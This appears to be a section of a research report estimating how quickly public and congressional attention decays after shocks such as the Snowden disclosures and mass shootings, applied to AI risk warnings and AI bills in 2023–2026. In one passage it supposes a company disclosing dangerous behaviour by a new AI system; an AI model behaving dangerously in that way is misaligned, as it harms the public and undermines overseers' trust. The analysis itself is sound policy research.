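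Nuclear accidents are closer to an AI catastrophe in some ways, but there have been too few to calculate a typical half-life. Of the events that Igarashi and colleagues studied, aviation accidents are probably the nearest equivalent, since they also involve a failure of complex technology. Attention to them had a half-life of 1.5 days during its fast phase. Attention to a nuclear accident would probably last longer, because new information can emerge for months as investigators measure radiation and people wait to go home.

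### The 2013 surveillance disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents about government surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, had leaked. The leak is more comparable to an AI employee's warning than a shooting is, because an insider revealed a danger that most people could not see for themselves.

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) tracked American web use from May 2013 to January 2014. Interest in privacy rose after Snowden's disclosures, but people hardly changed their behaviour even though coverage continued. Slashdot's summary of the research, *Privacy Behaviors Changed Little After Snowden*, adds that the initial spike was smaller than for other major news events and faded quickly. News coverage of surveillance therefore continued after the public's interest in looking it up had faded.

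Awareness lasted much longer. Rainie and Madden (2015), in *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, found that 87% of Americans had heard of the surveillance programmes nearly two years later. Of these, 25% (about 22% of all Americans) reported changing how they used technology. This seems to conflict with Preibusch's result, but some people may have exaggerated, and others may have made changes that did not appear in web data.

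Fear can also reduce the page views and searches used to measure attention. Views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell after the surveillance disclosures, possibly because readers thought the government was watching them. Similarly, if worry about AI leads people to avoid AI products, searches for those products could fall.

### AI warnings and their baselines

There seems to be no published daily or weekly series showing how attention faded after an AI warning. The available evidence can only suggest whether attention was higher long afterwards.

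On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If the statement raised the baseline share of people who name AI as the most important problem (MIP), the rise was too small to see three years later, when Gallup's technology category was still at 1% or less.

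Congressional attention did stay higher. The number of witnesses at AI hearings jumped in 2023 and had only partly fallen back by 2025. But the statement probably caused little of this increase. When it appeared, ChatGPT had been public for six months, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier.

The 27-country news study by Allaham and colleagues could provide a better test, because its articles begin well before the statement and end more than a year after it. Researchers could count the articles on existential risk by month and check whether coverage settled above its earlier level after the summer of 2023. The study has about 35 such articles a month, which is too few to estimate a reliable half-life in days.

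Employees of AI companies issued more warnings in September 2026. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he no longer thought AI could be developed safely. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Representative Greg Casar called for hearings and for Congress to pass the superintelligence ban that he and Senator Bernie Sanders supported.

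Some critics thought Congress was ignoring the warnings. One wrote that there had been "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens national security, privacy and employment, which is doubtful given that 102 witnesses appeared at AI hearings in 2025. Another noted that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. Committees often announce hearings only a week or so ahead, so an empty calendar is weak evidence of what they will do.

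The result for Gallup's technology category was the same in August and September 2026, but the September interviews may have ended before the warnings, so we can't conclude that the public ignored them.

To find out whether an episode left a higher baseline, a researcher could give each one a lasting effect and a temporary effect:

$$A_t=B+\sum_{j:\,t_j\le t}\left[D_j+M_j\,2^{-(t-t_j)/h}\right]+\varepsilon_t$$

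Here $t_j$ is the date of episode *j*, $D_j$ is the lasting rise, $M_j$ is the temporary jump and $\varepsilon_t$ is the residual. The sum includes every episode up to time *t*. Including several episodes matters for AI because a company may disclose dangerous behaviour by a new AI system while people are still discussing an employee's warning.

About 97% of a temporary jump disappears after five half-lives. With a half-life of one week, a researcher could start measuring the lasting effect after five weeks. With the 23-day half-life from Gallup's gun series, the wait would be nearly four months. Search data could therefore give a first indication by early December 2026 of whether the September warnings had a lasting effect, while the researcher would need to wait until around the new year to use MIP answers. The researcher should track searches for specific phrases about extinction or loss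 of control, because the data-centre votes in November would have raised searches for AI in general. A slow phase of decay like the one in Wikipedia views could still look like a lasting effect, so the researcher should check the estimate again after a year.

### Whether attention lasts long enough for a bill

If nothing renews attention, the share of the excess left after time *t* is $2^{-t/h}$, where *h* is the half-life. The table applies this formula to three American laws or votes, using a half-life of 5 days for searches and 23 days for MIP answers.

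| Event and response | Time between them | Excess left in searches | Excess left in MIP answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uvalde school shooting (2022) and a new gun law | 32 days | 1% | 38% |
| Sandy Hook shooting (2012) and the failed Senate vote | 124 days | below 0.1% | 2% |
| Surveillance disclosures (2013) and the USA FREEDOM Act | Almost two years | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Congress acted unusually quickly after Uvalde. Axios' *Uvalde tragedy captures America's fleeting attention* (2022) reports that the shooting came ten days after another in Buffalo, New York, and gave momentum to a growing debate about gun control. Senators from both parties had also argued over similar proposals for years, so they did not have to start from nothing. Quick responses can still be limited. The Hill's *Gun violence drops from record high as Americans’ top concern* reports that the month after Parkland,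 Congress provided $25 million for school safety but left out many of the gun controls the students wanted.

The USA FREEDOM Act, which restricted the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, did not depend on a surge of public interest. Parts of an older surveillance law were due to expire on 1 June 2015, so Congress had to decide what to do about them. President Obama signed the new law the next day.

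AI bills have mostly taken longer than a typical surge in attention would last. Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and it had not become law by early December. If extra attention has a half-life of 23 days, only about 1% of it would remain after five months. Members of Congress therefore have a better chance of using public attention if they prepare a bill before an accident, or if an expiring law forces Congress to return to the subject. In the first few weeks, a hearing is more realistic than a law.

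### How brief attention can leave lasting institutions

A policy can outlast the attention that helped create it. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, describe American policymaking as long periods of stability with occasional dramatic changes, a pattern political scientists call punctuated equilibrium. The creation of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, in 1965 was one of these changes.

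In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones argued that the issue-attention cycle understates what a surge in attention leaves behind. Downs had noted that new institutions usually survive, citing the Office of Economic Opportunity, which still existed after poverty had faded as a national issue. The government abolished it a few years later. Baumgartner and Jones gave institutions a much larger role. A new agency has staff, a budget and groups that depend on it, and it can influence for decades who takes part in decisions.

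Whether a surge of attention is enthusiastic or critical affects what kind of institution it produces. Enthusiasm for nuclear power after the Second World War helped create the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry. Critics had little influence at first, but when public opinion turned against nuclear power in the 1970s, Congress split the commission and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency.

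Attention to AI in 2023 also produced institutions that outlasted it. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that November. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing AI models but changed their emphasis. These changes resemble the pattern Peters and Hogwood found, in which governments often replaced or reorganised what they had created during a surge. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was less durable, because President Trump could revoke it without Congress's approval, and did so on his first day back in office.

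If Congress passed one of the three major federal proposals of late 2026 during a surge of worry, the new AI regulator could keep testing models after most people had stopped thinking about the event that prompted the law. But a regulator created mainly out of enthusiasm for beating China could end up like the early Atomic Energy Commission, promoting the industry it was supposed to restrain.
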